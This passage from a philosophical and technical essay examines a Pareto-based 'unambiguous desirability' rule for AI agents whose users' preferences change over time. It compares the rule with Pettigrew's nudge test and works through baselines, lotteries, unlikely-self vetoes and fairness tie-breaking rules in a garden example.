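Inaction always passes this test, so the agent always has at least one option. Many policies may pass, so the agent must also choose a Pareto-efficient one, meaning that no other passing policy is better for one self and worse for none. The test comes from game theory, where a deal is "individually rational" if no party would prefer to have no deal.

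Each self compares the reward it assigns to a plan with the reward it assigns to inaction, so nobody has to decide whether a unit of reward to the vegetable self equals a unit to the flower self. If the flower self multiplied all its rewards by a thousand, the rule would still allow the same plans. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Taylor, who is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. In their version, an AI system's encouragement determines which career Taylor comes to prefer. Suppose instead that the preference depends on whom Taylor happens to meet that year, so the agent doesn't cause the change. The present Taylor likes both careers equally, one possible later Taylor prefers cooking and another prefers teaching, but all three think that staying stuck is worst. No career is best for every self, yet the agent can encourage either one because every self prefers it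 to staying stuck.

The rule also respects unanimity. If every self preferred another plan to one that passes, that plan would pass too, so the first would not be efficient. The politician's publicity agent would therefore publish neither attack.

### Approval before and after

In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew (2023) considers a similar test for nudges, which is whether the person would approve of the nudge both before and after it. He finds this test too lenient. In his example, a person values adopting a child at 128 and staying child-free at 120. If she adopts, these values fall to 12 and 8. She ranks adopting higher both before and after, but Pettigrew thinks she would do better to stay child-free, keep her old values and live with a slight regret.

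His own test is therefore whether she approves of the nudge by her global utilities, which average the values of her different selves. If her present self has three times the weight of her later one, adopting is worth $\tfrac34\times128+\tfrac14\times12=99$. Staying child-free is worth 120, so the nudge fails the test.

Carroll and colleagues say that unambiguous desirability generalizes Pettigrew's test to long sequences of actions, but note that his test uses global utilities. ParetoUD uses each self's own utilities, like the simpler test that Pettigrew rejects. His counterexample to the simpler test works only because the choice changes the person's values. If her values were going to fall to 12 and 8 whatever she did, staying child-free would be worth $\tfrac34\times120+\tfrac14\times8=92$, and adopting would be better under any positive weights. So when the change in values does not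 depend on her choice, a plan that every self prefers to inaction also passes Pettigrew's test.

Pettigrew would allow some nudges that ParetoUD blocks. In another of his examples, the person at first values staying child-free at 12 and adopting at 8, but as a parent she would value staying child-free at 4 and adopting at 128. With the same weights, adopting is worth 38, so Pettigrew would allow the nudge. ParetoUD blocks it because the earlier self slightly prefers staying child-free, even if her values were going to change anyway. But ParetoUD needs less information, since it doesn't use the weights a person gives her selves. Pettigrew accepts that these weights are often harder to discover than her values, and that she may never have settled on any.

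### Two baselines for one garden

Which plans pass depends on what would happen without the agent. If the garden bed would stay empty, inaction scores (0, 0). Neither self dislikes the other's crop, so every plan passes. Requiring efficiency as well leaves five outcomes among plans that don't use chance: (5, 0), (3, 2), (2, 4), (1, 6) and (0, 10). The agent may not waste steps on a cage or on needless digging, but it may grow either crop throughout or change from one to the other at any of three points.

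The veto matters more if a self dislikes what the agent grows. Suppose each step of growing vegetables gives the flower self −1. Growing them at every step would give it −5, so the veto rules out that plan, and the agent can grow vegetables for at most two steps.

Suppose the rewards are the original ones again, and that without the agent the woman would have planted vegetables herself and then been too busy to replace them. Inaction then gives the vegetable self 5 and the flower self 0. Any plan that includes a step of flowers gives the vegetable self at most 3, so only growing vegetables throughout meets the requirement, and the agent does exactly what it would do under the initial reward. A plan that gave the vegetable self 0.01 less than inaction and the flower self a thousand would still fail.

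The rule thus fails to settle which plan to choose with one baseline and prevents any action with the other, although the woman's wishes are the same in both. The baselines differ in what she would have done on her own, which may be impossible to find out. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that inaction is hard to define in practice. They point to social media research, which has compared ranking algorithms with a reverse chronological feed, other algorithms, random recommendations and no platform at all. A plan could pass the rule against one of these baselines and fail it against another.

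Their own examples also lead to paralysis, since only inaction meets the requirement for the man who could become a conspiracy theorist and for the tired woman who could be nudged to exercise. They suggest that when no action is unambiguously good, developers should perhaps ask whether to build the system at all. That advice is sensible for a machine that changes people's beliefs, but it seems excessive for a gardener whose employer will merely want something else by summer.

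### Drawing lots between selves

The list of five outcomes gets shorter if the agent can use chance. At step 0, the agent could draw lots to grow flowers throughout with probability $p$ and vegetables throughout otherwise. The expected scores for the vegetable and flower selves are then $(5(1-p),\,10p)$. With $p=0.5$ this is (2.5, 5), which both selves prefer to changing crops at step 3. With $p=0.6$ it is (2, 6), which is better than (1, 6) for the vegetable self and equally good for the flower self. Likewise, $p=0.2$ gives (4, 2), which improves on (3, 2) for the vegetable self. The lotteries do better because each mixed-crop plan loses a step to replanting, so only the single-crop plans and lotteries between them remain.

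*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) describes the general method, called a mixture policy. In one of its examples, three actions give two objectives rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). Neither of the first two actions is better than the third for both objectives, but tossing a coin once to choose one of those two and repeating it forever gives each objective an expected reward of 1.5 per step.

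A lottery can seem fair between different people. *Fairness and risk attitudes* (Bradley and Stefansson, 2023) starts from the common judgement that a social planner should often use one to decide which of two people receives a good. But the gardener's selves are stages of one woman, who lives through the whole episode. When each step is scored by what she wants at that step, the plan with (1, 6) earns 7, the most possible. The lottery that beats it earns only $0.6\times6+0.4\times2=4.4$ on average.

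Both selves accept the lottery because each cares about steps that belong to the other. That is a good reason to refuse it for anyone who thinks a self should have authority mainly over its own time. Anyone who lets every self judge the whole episode can refuse it only by objecting to random choice itself. The survey notes that flipping a coin may be inappropriate when a policy determines a patient's treatment, and many people would object to it there.

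Lotteries also weaken the guarantee that no self will be worse off. Suppose that without the agent the woman would have grown vegetables and changed to flowers at step 3, for a score of (2, 4). A lottery with $p=0.5$ passes the test because it gives (2.5, 5) on average. But if the lottery picks vegetables, the flower self gets nothing instead of the 4 it would have had without the agent. The agent must also commit to the result. If it applied the test again at step 3, keeping the vegetables would fail, because the woman would plant flowers herself if the agent did nothing.

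In a long task, the agent can get almost the same benefit as a lottery by giving each self a turn. In a garden that lasts a hundred steps, an even lottery between the two crops gives (49.5, 99) on average. Growing vegetables until step 49 and then changing to flowers gives (49, 98) with certainty. The lottery's advantage is about one per cent, and few people would let chance decide the whole garden for that.

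### Vetoes from selves who may never exist

Carroll and colleagues include in Θ every reward function that has a nonzero probability of occurring under at least one policy, so a very unlikely self has the same veto as a certain one. Suppose the bed would otherwise stay empty, and there is a one-in-a-million chance that the woman will come to want it left wild. That possible self gives −1 to every step at which the bed holds a crop, so every plan that grows anything fails, and would still fail if the score were −0.001.

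The agent cannot avoid the veto by planning to clear the bed if she comes to want this, because the expectation in $J_\theta(\pi)$ covers every episode the policy might produce, including the 999,999 in a million in which she never holds that wish. Even if the possible self judged only the episodes in which it appeared, it would object to any crops grown before it appeared.

Carroll and colleagues point out that adding a self to Θ makes the first condition harder to meet and the second easier. More selves can veto a plan, but a plan that survives is also less likely to have a rival that is at least as good for all of them. Listing more of the ways a person might change can therefore make the rule more restrictive without making it any better at choosing among the plans that pass.

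One repair is to ignore any self whose probability is below a threshold, such as 1 per cent. The result then depends on how finely the modeller divides the possibilities. If the wish for a wild garden comes in 200 slightly different versions, each with a probability of 0.3 per cent, the agent ignores them all, although together they have a probability of 60 per cent. Weighting each self's gains and losses by its probability would avoid this problem, but the agent would then be maximizing a weighted sum, which again requires a common scale.

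### Choosing among the plans that remain

When several plans pass and none beats another, Carroll and colleagues break the tie arbitrarily. They suggest that later work could use methods from social choice theory to divide the gains over inaction fairly. In the garden with an empty bed, how the tie is broken matters a lot, because the tied plans include those with the best and worst outcomes for each self.

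The maximin rule picks the plan whose lowest score is highest. Siddique, Li and Cao (2026), in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, warn that this often leads to inefficient results, because it considers only whoever is worst off. They use a generalized Gini welfare function instead, which sorts the scores from lowest to highest and gives lower scores more weight. For two selves with scores $x$ and $y$ it is

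$$G=\omega_1\min(x,y)+\omega_2\max(x,y),\qquad \omega_1>\omega_2>0$$

A third possibility is the bargaining solution of the mathematician John Nash, which multiplies the parties' gains over what each would get if they failed to agree. Inaction can serve as the failure to agree. With an empty bed as the baseline, the rules give these results:

| Rule | Choice without lotteries | Chance of flowers throughout, with lotteries | The same chance if the flower self's marks are divided by four |
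|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | (3, 2) or (2, 4) | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Gini, weights 0.8 and 0.2 | (2, 4) | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Gini, weights 0.6 and 0.4 | (0, 10) | 1 | 0 |
| Nash bargaining | (2, 4) | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Siddique and colleagues argue that policies that use chance can be fairer than those that don't. That is true here by the maximin standard, since a lottery raises the lowest score from 2 to 3.33. But maximin and the Gini function both require comparing one self's scores with the other's, which ParetoUD does not. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, a change of units alone switches the agent from flowers throughout to vegetables throughout.

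The bargaining solution avoids this problem, because dividing one self's marks by four divides every product by four without changing their order. But it violates Harsanyi's independence axiom, and it requires someone to decide how many parties there are. If each step's self is a separate party with its own factor in the product, the chance of flowers equals the share of selves who want them. That is one half in the original garden, but it would be five sixths if the woman wanted vegetables only at step 0. If she would have grown vegetables throughout on her own, none of these rules can help the flower self, because only one outcome makes no self worse off and there is no gain to divide.
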